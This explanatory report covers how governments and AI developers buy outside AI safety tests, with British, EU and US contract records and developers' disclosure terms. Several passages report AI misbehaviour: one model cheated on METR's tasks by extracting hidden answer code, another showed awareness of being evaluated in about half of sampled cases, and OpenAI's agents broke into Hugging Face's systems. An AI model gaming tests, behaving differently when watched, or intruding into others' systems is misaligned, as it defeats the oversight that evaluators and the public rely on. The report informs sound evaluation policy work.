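# Procurement design for external AI safety testing contracts

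## What does a buyer get when it commissions an outside AI safety test?

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can or will do that could cause serious harm, or of how well its safeguards hold. AI companies run these tests on their own systems before release. Companies and governments also commission outside organisations to build, run or review tests, partly for their specialist knowledge and partly because few people trust a company to assess itself. The trade is young and small. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported an estimate by the head of Fathom, a nonprofit that has pushed for laws on independent checks of AI companies, that there are a few dozen testing organisations worldwide.

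Procurement is how a buyer chooses an outside tester, agrees a price and writes down what each side owes the other. The buyer usually receives a report containing scores, examples of the system's behaviour, and the tester's judgement of what they mean. The company that built the system may then add safeguards, postpone the release, or publish a summary alongside the new model.

### The kinds of work

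OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) divides the company's outside assessments into three types: independent evaluations, in which testers apply their own methods to a model; reviews of OpenAI's methods; and probing by subject-matter experts. The list is a useful start but incomplete, and "independent evaluation" covers two jobs that a buyer could purchase separately.

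One of those jobs is building the test, which means writing tasks that measure a dangerous ability and not something that merely resembles it. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives examples of tasks that can fail to do this: questions about pathogens may measure ordinary knowledge of microbiology, and a hacking exercise may measure skill at solving puzzles.

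The other job is running the test, often on an unreleased model that the tester reaches over the internet. Much of the effort goes into elicitation, which means getting the strongest performance the system is capable of. The tester builds software that lets the model use tools, keep notes and retry failed steps, and decides how much computing to use on each attempt. These choices affect the result considerably. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, in which letting the model work through ten times as much text improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still improving at the highest limit the institute tried.

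Red teaming, in which the tester tries to get past a model's safeguards as a criminal would, is a separate exercise that OpenAI leaves off its list of three. When the same institute tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 model against hacking requests, its experts found one attack pattern that worked across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied, and they wrote custom software to apply it repeatedly. The buyer gets a list of weaknesses and perhaps some idea of how much skill and money it takes to find one.

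Some buyers want to know how much a model adds to an ordinary person's abilities, which requires human subjects. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a physical laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. All of them could use the internet, and roughly half could also use the leading AI models of the time. Their tasks modelled the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core steps, as did five of the 76 without it. The trial could not rule out a moderate benefit because so few people finished. A later pooled analysis estimated a gain of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

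Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, made a similar comparison using computer-based biology problems and found novices with AI 4.16 times more accurate than novices without. A government that had bought only one of these two studies would have formed a rather different view of much the same danger depending on which one it bought.

Expert probing is quicker and less structured. For GPT-5 and an earlier agent product, OpenAI gave a panel of biology experts a version of the model that refuses nothing and let them try their own scenarios. The experts then scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a beginner. The buyer gets informed opinion, which can catch things a fixed set of questions misses but is hard to compare across models.

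In a methods review, outsiders assess the buyer's own test but take no new measurements. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and alter, OpenAI ran its own experiment to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it through further training. It asked outsiders to criticise the methods and results over several weeks, on the grounds that few organisations beyond the big AI companies had the equipment to repeat the experiment. OpenAI changed the experiment in response to their comments.

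Since 2026 testers have also begun to work inside developers' offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the practice to March of that year, when one employee of the nonprofit METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system that the AI company Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. In November OpenAI announced four such arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The largest team whose size is public comes from Apollo Research, a group that studies whether AI systems work covertly against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months. Another of the four, Goodfire, will analyse models during training. Because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's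 *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, this work is closer to consultancy than to inspection, even if Goodfire also publishes what it finds.

The labels for this work are still changing. By September 2026 OpenAI had gone from three forms of third-party evaluation to four categories. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists them: reviews of the company's arguments that a system is safe, tests of critical safeguards, tests of dangerous capabilities, and investigations of serious incidents. A buyer that writes only "third-party evaluation" into a contract therefore specifies very little about the work it will get.

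### Buyer, tester and developer

The purchase involves up to three parties. The buyer commissions and pays for the test, the tester does the work, and the developer is the company whose system is tested.

In one common arrangement, a government buys a test of another organization's system. The government has no particular reason to want a flattering result, but it also has no control over the system. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* describes a case where this lack of control extended to the results. In February 2025 the institute, part of the US Department of Commerce, chose Scale AI as the first outside tester to assess models on its behalf. Developers could choose whether to take part and, afterwards, whether to share their results with the institute.

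In the other arrangement, the developer buys a test of its own system. It can give the tester access whenever it likes, but it also has a product to launch and a stake in the report's conclusions.

Some outside testers take no money from the developers whose models they test. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, but some decline. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, but that it gets access to unreleased models and can use the companies' products without paying for all the computing. It says this gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. The public relies on the test results but is not a party to the agreements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers who give testers non-public information usually do so through one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see.

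### Why this is hard to buy

Poor testing is hard to spot even after the buyer has received the report. If a tester reports that a model could not help anybody make a weapon, the model may lack that ability, or the tester may have lacked the skill, time or computing power to bring it out. The report can look much the same in either case, and the buyer may never find out which is true, because a missed danger may not cause visible harm while anyone is still looking.

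Even a careful tester may be unsure of the answer. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate how long a task, measured in human working time, the model could complete half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding those attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR called none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

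That report was unusually frank. A less scrupulous tester could have reported only the 11 hours, and a buyer without its own experts would have had little reason to object. Buyers also have no settled technical standard to check the work against, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that this makes results from different testers hard to compare. Some models also show signs of recognising when they are being tested. OpenAI's playbook describes an Apollo Research evaluation that put GPT-5.5 in a situation where a high score might count against it. The model answered correctly anyway, but in 52% of those samples its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of awareness that it was being evaluated. A good result is therefore limited evidence of how a model will behave outside the test.

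A tester also can't tell from a specification how much work will be needed, because that depends on what the system turns out to do. If a model cheats, the tester has to check many attempts by hand, which can change the result substantially. For the earlier GPT-5.4, human review cut METR's estimate from roughly 13 hours to about 6. If a model's score keeps rising with more computing, the tester has a reason to spend more. The workload of an investigation is even harder to predict. When METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying how its AI agents had broken into the systems of the company Hugging Face, there was so much material that they had to hand substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

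A test also depends on access, which only the developer can give. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides this into access to the model, information about the model, and time. "Black-box" access to the model lets the tester send requests and read the answers. "Grey-box" access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings or the ability to train it further. "White-box" access lets the tester examine and alter everything. Deeper access allows better tests but makes leaks more damaging. The deepest access any outside tester had to GPT-5, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), was to versions without safety filters or without training to refuse harmful requests, both of which count as black-box access.

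The clearest shortfall is in time. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model and cut down its plans to fit, but then got four. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists three weeks for METR's work on GPT-5 in August 2025 and eight days for SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5 the following April, but these figures don't establish a trend because the two testers had different jobs.

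Working inside the developer's offices only partly eases the problem of access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff may ask for more access during their six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the founder of another research group complaining that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal messages. A tester can promise skill and effort but not access, and a government buyer can promise access only if the developer agrees or the law compels it.

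### Ways of choosing a tester

In a *sealed bid* competition, the buyer publishes a description of the work, and testers submit offers in secret by a deadline. The buyer compares the offers only after the deadline, on price alone or on price and quality together.

A *framework* is a standing list of suppliers that the buyer has approved, usually with general terms in place. When a job comes up, the buyer awards a contract, known as a *call-off*, under those terms. The buyer may hold a short competition among the listed suppliers or, where the rules allow, pick one directly.

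In a *negotiation*, the buyer and tester discuss the scope, price and terms before they commit, and either can change its position. The buyer may negotiate with one tester or several at once.

In a *direct award*, the buyer gives the contract to a chosen supplier without competition, usually because the work is urgent or because the buyer believes nobody else can do it. The two sides may still negotiate the price.

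A *grant* is money given for a purpose, often a project the recipient proposed. The recipient normally has more say over methods and publication than a contractor would, and the funder has less power to require a particular product.

A *bounty* is a reward that the buyer advertises for a defined result, such as a working method of bypassing a safeguard. Anyone who meets the conditions can claim it. People who search and find nothing generally bear their own costs.

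### Private and common cost

How well these formats work depends partly on the kind of cost the tester faces. A *private cost* is specific to one tester, and only that tester knows it. A *common cost* would be the same for every tester, and each can only estimate it.

When a homeowner asks three builders to quote for a new bathroom floor, some of the costs are private, meaning they are particular to one builder and hidden from its rivals. For example, one builder can do the job cheaply because it is based nearby and has a crew with no other work that week. Other costs are common, meaning they are the same whoever wins the job. If the joists under the old floor are rotten, replacing them will take any of the builders the same timber and extra days, and all three must guess whether they are rotten until somebody lifts the boards.

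In an AI safety test, private cost depends on the tester's salaries, its other commitments and whether it already owns a suitable set of tasks. Common cost comes from delays if the developer hands over the model late and from extra checking if the model cheats. These costs overlap because an experienced team will tell cheating from honest success faster than a new one, which makes part of the cost of the extra checking private.

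## How do governments buy these tests?

Governments publish notices of much of what they buy, and these are the main evidence of which procurement formats they use for AI safety tests. An award notice is usually a standard form on which the buyer enters the supplier, the value, the legal procedure and often the number of offers. Buyers rarely enter the losing prices, so a notice can show how many testers bid but usually not how much their prices differed.

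### Britain's early purchases

The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose commercial team buys on the institute's behalf. DSIT made some of the institute's earliest purchases without competition. In January 2024 DSIT (2024) awarded £235,084 to FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, for biology tests in which the model could use software tools. The Public Contracts Regulations 2015, which then covered most government purchases, allowed a direct award when only one supplier could do the work for technical reasons. DSIT cited that exception but did not explain what only FutureHouse could do.

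There were other direct awards that year. AISI bought twelve weeks of cyber testing and advice on safeguards from the start of February, then amended the notice in April to change the end date and set the value at £293,151 (AISI, 2024). Another 2024 notice on Find a Tender, the government's register of larger contracts, shows that DSIT used the same technical exception to choose Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that later won much bigger work through competition.

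The institute has also invited bids. On 13 August 2024 it advertised a £950,000 contract in DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024). It used the open procedure, the simplest kind of sealed bidding, in which any supplier can read the documents and make an offer. Suppliers had a month to bid, at their own expense, and DSIT kept the right not to award the contract. The contract was to run for 12 months, with a possible six-month extension.

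Three suppliers bid, and Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm, won. The award notice, DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025), describes the work as writing questions or tasks, drawing up marking schemes, and supplying experts to attempt the same tasks and grade the answers. Deloitte would also support the institute's trials with human subjects. It expected to subcontract 9% of the work, for laboratory studies.

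The contract was worth £950,000, exactly the advertised estimate. Deloitte may have bid the whole budget, or DSIT may have entered the budget in place of the bid on the form. Either way, although the contract was open to every supplier, outsiders can learn very little from it about what the bidders thought the work would cost.

The award criteria are no clearer. The award notice lists only "price", but DSIT had told bidders in the original advertisement that price was not the only criterion and that the full list was in the tender documents. The FutureHouse notice also lists only "price", although FutureHouse had no competitor for the contract. "Price" appears again in the notice for a £400,000 set of biology benchmarks that AISI bought in 2024. It looks like a default entry, so statistics compiled from these notices would probably overstate how often Britain buys safety tests from the cheapest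 bidder.

### Call-offs from the AI list

Most of the institute's known purchases since then have gone through RM6200, a standing list of AI suppliers. The Crown Commercial Service, the government's central purchasing agency, set it up as a *dynamic purchasing system*, which is similar to a traditional framework except that suppliers who meet the entry conditions can join at any time, not only at the start. The agency checks suppliers' basic credentials when they join. When a department needs work done, it invites the suppliers in the relevant category to bid, scores their offers and awards a call-off.

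Under the 2015 regulations, the department must invite every supplier in the category. Contracts Finder (2024), a second government register, describes such a call-off more loosely, as "a mini-competition or direct purchase" from the list. A notice with that label and no bid count doesn't show whether anyone competed.

The smaller call-offs cover a wide range of subjects. The institute paid £459,000 in 2024 for a planned suite of tests of cyber-attack abilities. In November of that year it bought help with its threat models, which are accounts of who might attack an AI system's safeguards and how. The notice on Contracts Finder (2024) lists the value as £298,000 to £600,000, but DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024) gives it as £298,630 and names the winner as Faculty, a London AI company. In January 2026 the institute began a six-month contract worth £348,959 for ways of spotting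 risks as AI spreads through critical national infrastructure (AISI, 2026). DSIT's *CNI Monitoring* names the winner as RAND Europe, a research institute.

Speed is one attraction of the list. The open competition for chemistry and biology tests took 150 days from the bid deadline to the signed contract, nearly two months longer than the three months DSIT had required bidders to hold their offers open. The call-offs with published dates took between 12 days and about 15 weeks from the deadline to the award or start date. The comparison is rough because the jobs differ in kind and size. Speed matters because AI developers can release several new models in five months, and a test designed around the old ones may need changing before the work begins.

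The largest of these call-offs is also the best documented. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records a contract for research and tests on models' hacking skills and their ability to act on their own. Eighteen suppliers bid, 13 of them small or medium-sized. DSIT gave 70% of the marks to quality, 20% to price and 10% to social value, meaning wider public benefits that a bidder offers alongside the work. Rethink Priorities UK won and agreed the contract with DSIT on 1 July 2025.

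Suppliers competed for the contract through the list, without a fresh public advertisement. On the form, DSIT entered the procedure as an award "without prior publication of a call for competition", which sounds like a direct award. But the explanation beside it is "RM6200 AI DPS Call-off", and the 18 tenders confirm that there was competition.

DSIT initially estimated the contract's value at £2.5 million but awarded it at £5 million. It gave no reason for the difference and recorded no options to extend. Rethink Priorities may have bid far above the estimate, which was possible because price counted for only a fifth of the marks. DSIT may instead have enlarged the job or raised the contract's maximum value to allow for later work. The notice is consistent with all of these explanations, which imply very different costs for testing.

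Eighteen bids is a lot for a field with only a few dozen testing organisations worldwide. It suggests that many firms outside the field thought they could do the work, perhaps because cyber security is already a large industry. Chemistry and biology may have drawn only three bids because fewer people know both dangerous pathogens and language models. The procurement routes also differed, which could explain part of the gap, and the number of bids doesn't show how many were good.

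### Funds, grants and late notices

The institute has also paid others to handle part of the buying. In October 2024 it hired Smarter Society to administer a fund for outside evaluations, which DSIT (2025) says was meant "to massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite". The fund would also support research into how well models refuse harmful requests and how people get round those refusals. The contract ran for just over five months and was worth £2.3 million, out of a possible £5.3 million. In the notice, DSIT did not separate the administrator's fee from any money meant for the people who would build the tests, or name any of those people. Buying tests through an administrator can therefore leave the public record without details of who builds them.

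That notice appeared in October 2025, more than six months after the contract had ended. Another notice was also late. In December 2024 the institute gave Rethink Priorities a £545,000 call-off contract to build "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The institute wanted separate tests of each skill needed for a cyber-attack. DSIT (2025) published the award on 2 October 2025, two days after the contract finished. The notice misspells the winner's name and lists the purchase under "Surveillance system", so a rival searching for research contracts could easily have missed it.

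Other notices are hard to find simply because their titles don't describe what is being bought. DSIT (2025) arranged to pay for participants and a software platform for about 20 trials of how much AI helps people with a task, and for 20 to 40 studies of AI's effects on people. The notice is titled only "5000000", which is probably the price in pounds, since the FutureHouse notice also has its price as its title.

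The institute gives grants for work that researchers propose themselves. DSIT (2025) invited applications to its Challenge Fund in July 2025, offering £50,000 to £200,000 for each project on safe and secure AI, including tools, evaluations and safeguards. Applicants could come from anywhere in the world and suggest topics outside the institute's priorities. They were not competing on price to do the same work. The call appeared on the contracts register, but DSIT marked the procedure as "GRANT" and the contract type as not applicable.

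### A new law and a planned framework

The Procurement Act 2023 took effect on 24 February 2025 and replaced the 2015 regulations for new purchases. Buyers can still run an open procedure, or they can design their own competition, called a competitive flexible procedure, with stages for negotiation or demonstrations. The Act replaces dynamic purchasing systems with similar open lists called dynamic markets. Existing lists, such as RM6200, can continue for a time under the old rules, so the institute could keep using RM6200 after the law changed.

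A buyer can still award a contract directly when only one supplier is suitable, but it normally has to publish its reasons first. DSIT did this in May 2025 when it chose Mila, a research institute in Montreal, to support the International AI Safety Report, which is a survey of the science and not a test. DSIT argued on Find a Tender that Mila had the largest concentration of academic deep-learning researchers and that the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, had shaped the institute to suit this kind of research. The award notice there gives a value of £720,000 and a standstill of eight working days, during which DSIT could not sign and a rival could object.

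DSIT (2025) explained much less in October 2025, when it paid SaferAI, a Paris organisation, £63,542.92 to review the institute's own methods for assessing risk. It used the old form and cited "absence of competition for technical reasons" as both the ground for the award and the explanation. It recorded one tender but also a highest offer of £64,000, and it gave both technical quality and price a weighting of 100. The sum was small, and reviewing a method takes far less equipment than running a test, so it's not obvious from the notice why only one organisation could do the review.

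The Act also exempts some research and development services altogether. Stotles' *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme* records that one British buyer used this exemption for up to eight contracts to develop AI tutoring tools. The exemption could also matter to the institute, which files most of its test purchases under research codes, but the award notices for its tests do not cite the exemption.

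The new law was also meant to support a framework for buying AI safety tests. In January 2025, DSIT's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025) announced that the department was considering a three-year agreement with several suppliers, worth an estimated £19.5 million. The work would include chemistry and biology, cyber misuse, safeguards, criminal misuse, persuasion, autonomous systems and the supply of people for surveys. Suppliers would have to meet security standards. DSIT planned to meet suppliers in February and publish a tender on 1 May, but stressed that the procurement might not go ahead.

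The framework does not seem to have been set up. No tender appears to have followed, and in January 2026 the institute was still buying from the general AI list. That list is open to many kinds of AI supplier, whereas DSIT had wanted to exclude firms that only install or license AI products. A specialist framework might have attracted fewer weak bids, but it could also have shut out organisations founded after it began.

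### The European Commission's six lots

The European Commission put a whole programme of testing into one tender, worth €9,080,000 in total according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The buyer is the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that apply to general-purpose models. It needs outside help because the Act allows it to evaluate those models itself and to require changes or restrict a model's availability. The British and American institutes depend mainly on developers' cooperation, so the Commission is better placed to get its testers access.

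The tender's six lots are separate contracts, and a supplier can bid for the ones that suit it. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety* sets them out as follows:

- Lot 1: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- Lot 2: cyber-attacks
- Lot 3: loss of control over AI systems
- Lot 4: harmful manipulation
- Lot 5: sociotechnical risks, which arise from the way AI systems and society interact
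- Lot 6: software, cloud support and methods for running tests, especially of AI agents

The first five lots have similar tasks, in varying amounts. The supplier holds workshops with the AI Office to work out how harm could occur and what level of risk should cause concern. It brings in existing public tests and builds new ones that only the Commission will hold. Private tests are valuable because a developer can't train a model on questions it has never seen. The supplier also writes a standard procedure and reporting template, and regularly briefs the Commission on new models, incidents and ways to get better performance from a system.

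The Commission can also call for complex evaluations on demand, including red teaming and trials with human subjects. These could be the most expensive part of the work, and neither side can know in advance how many the Commission will want or which models they will involve.

The reference number, EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032, suggests an open procedure, because the same department used "OP" in the reference for its *Design, Development and Deployment of Public-Facing Multilingual Chatbots*, whose specifications name that procedure. The Commission buys under the EU Financial Regulation, which allows it to choose the lowest price, the lowest cost over the life of the purchase, or the best ratio of quality to price. Werner (2025) reports in *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* that bids were due on 25 August 2025 and that the money came from the Digital Europe Programme,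 the EU's fund for digital technology.

The winners announced their selection early in 2026, about five months after the deadline. Britain's open competition took about as long. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes the team for Lot 1. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, leads the team, with SecureBio and SaferAI as partners. The subcontractors are GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for weapons expertise, and Equistamp for test engineering. The work will last three years.

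SecureBio (2026) plans to fit existing tests, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, into the Commission's system and to write new ones where there are gaps. It will also measure how well human experts do on the same tasks. Its existing tests lowered its own cost for part of this lot.

Technopolis Group, a policy research consultancy, won the lot on sociotechnical risks. Its collaborators include the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. They began in January and will work until the end of 2028, carrying out extra evaluations "as required". Technopolis had earlier helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice for general-purpose AI, so it knew the buyer and the rules it would be testing against. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on Lot 4, where it will do red teaming, but it did not name the lead organisation in its announcement.

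None of these announcements gives a price, the number of rival bids or the weight the Commission put on quality. The Commission's short description of the tender doesn't give values for individual lots either. If the six lots were equal in value, which they need not be, each would be worth about €1.5 million, or roughly €500,000 a year over three years. Six organisations would have to share that amount for Lot 1. Britain's cyber and autonomy contract is worth more than half as much as the whole EU tender.

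Five of the lots each cover a single kind of risk, which gives specialists a chance to lead without expertise in every area. But the lots depend on one another. A supplier that writes tests of hacking or loss of control will probably need the software from Lot 6 to run them, and if different suppliers build the two, the European Commission has to make them work together. The Commission has since cited the tender's lot on AI agents as part of its response to agents, whose risks it is still working out how to regulate.

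### The United States: agreements to buy later

The US government's testing centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to NIST's document of the same name. The latest name follows an executive order of September 2026 that, according to the Commerce Department, replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch.

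The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. It also reported in November 2026 that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

NIST's main known purchase of tests began in April 2025, when its request *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) invited suppliers to bid for work that the agency would order as needed. The competition was open to all and followed simplified rules for commercial services. NIST amended the request several times and moved the deadline from 9 May to 17 June.

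On 14 August NIST chose five suppliers: Battelle Memorial Institute, Deloitte Consulting, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science. Deloitte's British arm already held the AI Security Institute's chemistry and biology contract, and SecureBio joined the winning EU consortium a few months later. The award notice doesn't include the number of applicants or NIST's selection criteria.

The five received *basic ordering agreements*. Each sets out the kind of services a supplier may provide, the clauses that will apply and how the two sides will price future orders. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing, such an agreement is not a contract. NIST has not promised to buy anything, and the supplier has not yet promised to do specific work for a set price. A contract exists only once NIST places an order and the supplier accepts it. Federal Compass,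 a company that tracks federal contracts, explains in *AI ASSESSING CHEMICAL AND BIOLOGICAL CAPABILITIES BOA* that agencies use these agreements when they don't yet know what they will need, how much of it or at what price.

This arrangement suits AI tests because NIST can agree the legal terms before it knows which models will raise concerns, then define a job once it has seen one that does. The supplier bears the risk of keeping biologists and engineers available for orders that never come.

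The one-year agreements began on 18 August 2025, and NIST could extend them for up to four more years. Federal Compass lists one order to SecureBio, placed on 17 October 2025 and worth about $331,800, or 11% of the $3 million ceiling. Signature Science (2025) also describes task orders under a $3 million ceiling, and NIST calls that figure the total for the agreement. It isn't entirely clear whether the five suppliers share one ceiling or have $3 million each. If they share it, NIST could order an average of only $600,000 a year over the full five years, less than twice the value of SecureBio's order.

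The Defense Department had used a related arrangement, the blanket purchase agreement, for AI testing in 2022. Under such an agreement, a buyer settles terms with a supplier for services it expects to need repeatedly, then places individual orders. Here too, the buyer commits no money until it places an order.

NIST used the simplified rules available for smaller purchases rather than sealed bidding, which would have been hard to use. US federal law requires agencies to request sealed bids when they have time, expect more than one bid, don't need to discuss the offers with bidders, and will decide the award only on price and price-related factors. Otherwise, they must request competitive proposals, which they can judge on quality and discuss with suppliers.

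The American term is narrower than the usual sense of a sealed bid, which can include marks for quality. A buyer that cares whether a tester can get the best performance out of a model will not want to choose on price alone, and may need to discuss methods with bidders. The government rewrote the Federal Acquisition Regulation in 2025, but Congress set these conditions by statute, which a new regulation cannot repeal.

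### Access without a purchase

The American centre buys questions from SecureBio, but it relies on voluntary agreements with developers for access to the models it tests. In August 2024 it signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes as the first of their kind. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect new government priorities.

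The agreements between the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AI developers let the centre test models before and after release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time of the announcement, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies could take part, and some testing could happen in classified settings.

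NIST's announcement mentions no payment in either direction. Developers probably provide access for free and the government pays for its own testing, though the announcement does not rule out other terms. The government learns what the models can do, and the developers get feedback they can use to improve their products. If no money changes hands, procurement records will not show a price for early access to an unreleased model, the most valuable part of the exchange.

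The centre also has a cooperative research and development agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for computing on data that its owner doesn't want to reveal. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces that the two will work together on more private ways of testing. Under such agreements, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but cannot pay its partner, so the centre still has to buy any finished product it wants by a fixed date.

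### The purchases compared

The table covers the purchases with the fullest records, and the Challenge Fund for comparison. "Not stated" means the item is missing from the buyer's award notice or, for the EU tender, from the winners' announcements.

| Purchase | Procedure | Bids | Award criteria | Value | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: biology tests using software tools, January 2024 | Direct award | 1 | "Price" | £235,084 | FutureHouse |
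| Britain: administration of evaluation fund, October 2024 | Call-off | Not stated | Not stated | £2.3 million | Smarter Society |
| Britain: capture-the-flag exercises, December 2024 | Call-off | Not stated | Not stated | £545,000 | Rethink Priorities |
| Britain: chemistry and biology tests, February 2025 | Open procedure | 3 | Price and others; weights only in tender documents | £950,000 | Deloitte |
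| Britain: cyber and autonomy tests, July 2025 | Call-off | 18 | Quality 70, price 20, social value 10 | £5 million (estimate £2.5 million) | Rethink Priorities UK |
| Britain: review of risk methods, October 2025 | Direct award | 1 | Technical 100, price 100, as entered | £63,542.92 | SaferAI |
| Britain: Challenge Fund, 2025 | Grants | Not applicable | Not stated in the call | £50,000 to £200,000 each | Several projects intended |
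| European Commission: six lots, 2025–26 | Open procedure, judging by the reference number | Not stated | Not stated | €9.08 million in total | FAR.AI consortium (Lot 1); Technopolis Group and collaborators (Lot 5) |
| United States: chemical and biological tests, August 2025 | Basic ordering agreements under simplified rules | Not stated | Not stated | $3 million ceiling; one known order of about $331,800 | Battelle, Deloitte, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio, Signature Science |

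## How do AI companies buy tests, and does it matter that the company tested chooses and pays?

AI companies do not publish award notices, so outsiders know much less about their purchases than about government purchases. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own descriptions and from testers, who can usually disclose only what their contracts allow. The developer typically invites a tester with the right expertise, and Brundage and colleagues find that the two almost always negotiate the terms in private.

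A developer that commissions an external safety test chooses the tester and often pays them too. A lenient report could benefit the developer but harm everyone else who relies on it.

### What developers disclose

OpenAI has published the most about its terms. It offers outside testers money, free or subsidised use of its models, or both, and the payment never depends on the result. A tester therefore can't earn more from a contract by giving a good verdict, but it may still wonder whether it will get another contract after a harsh report.

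Testers also sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI's released contract excerpts allow a tester to use its results in non-commercial research, but the tester must first submit any publication to OpenAI and get written approval. OpenAI says it reviews these publications to protect confidential information and check facts, although the published clause does not limit it to those grounds. The confidential material includes unreleased models, their outputs and the terms of the agreement, so a tester bound by these terms would need permission to reveal what OpenAI had paid.

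Another excerpt, apparently from a different agreement, lets researchers publish non-commercial work without approval if the results come from a version that the public can use. Results from earlier versions stay restricted, including those from versions with fewer safeguards that OpenAI never releases. Most other information stops being confidential after two years, but trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain secret. So a tester that found something alarming in a version without safeguards could not freely publish it when the model launched. It could try to repeat the finding on the released model, but the safeguards might prevent that.

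Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares OpenAI with seven other developers. OpenAI writes its own summary of each tester's findings for the system card, the document it publishes alongside a new model. It asks the tester to confirm the facts but has the final say on what goes in.

Anthropic's terms are similar in some ways. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research were the outside testers of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model, and they could publish their work after Anthropic had reviewed and possibly redacted it. They sent Anthropic summaries of their early findings. Anthropic tried to reproduce those findings and also wrote its own account of what the testers found. The comparison gives no payment terms for Anthropic.

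Google DeepMind pays its testers for their time but does not name them. The testers choose their own methods, then give the company their analyses, raw data and test materials. The company's own experts rate how severe the harms are and write the reports, so replacing a lenient tester with a strict one would solve only part of the problem.

xAI told the institute that it had commissioned outside tests, but did not say from whom. The Chinese developer Z.ai has worked with a research academy that answers to a government ministry, and it lets testers publish without approval after a model's release. The institute found no mention of such testing for the leading models of Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

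These companies all build large models and know the testers. A company that only uses AI in its products may not know which testers to invite. In 2025, Singapore ran a pilot that paired companies deploying AI with specialist testers. An organization that arranges such pairings could also choose the tester instead of the company, even if the company still paid.

### The European rule on independent testers

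The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a reason to buy outside tests. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs and complies gets a legal presumption that it meets its obligations under the AI Act. According to Brundage and colleagues, many developers had signed by January 2026, though Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

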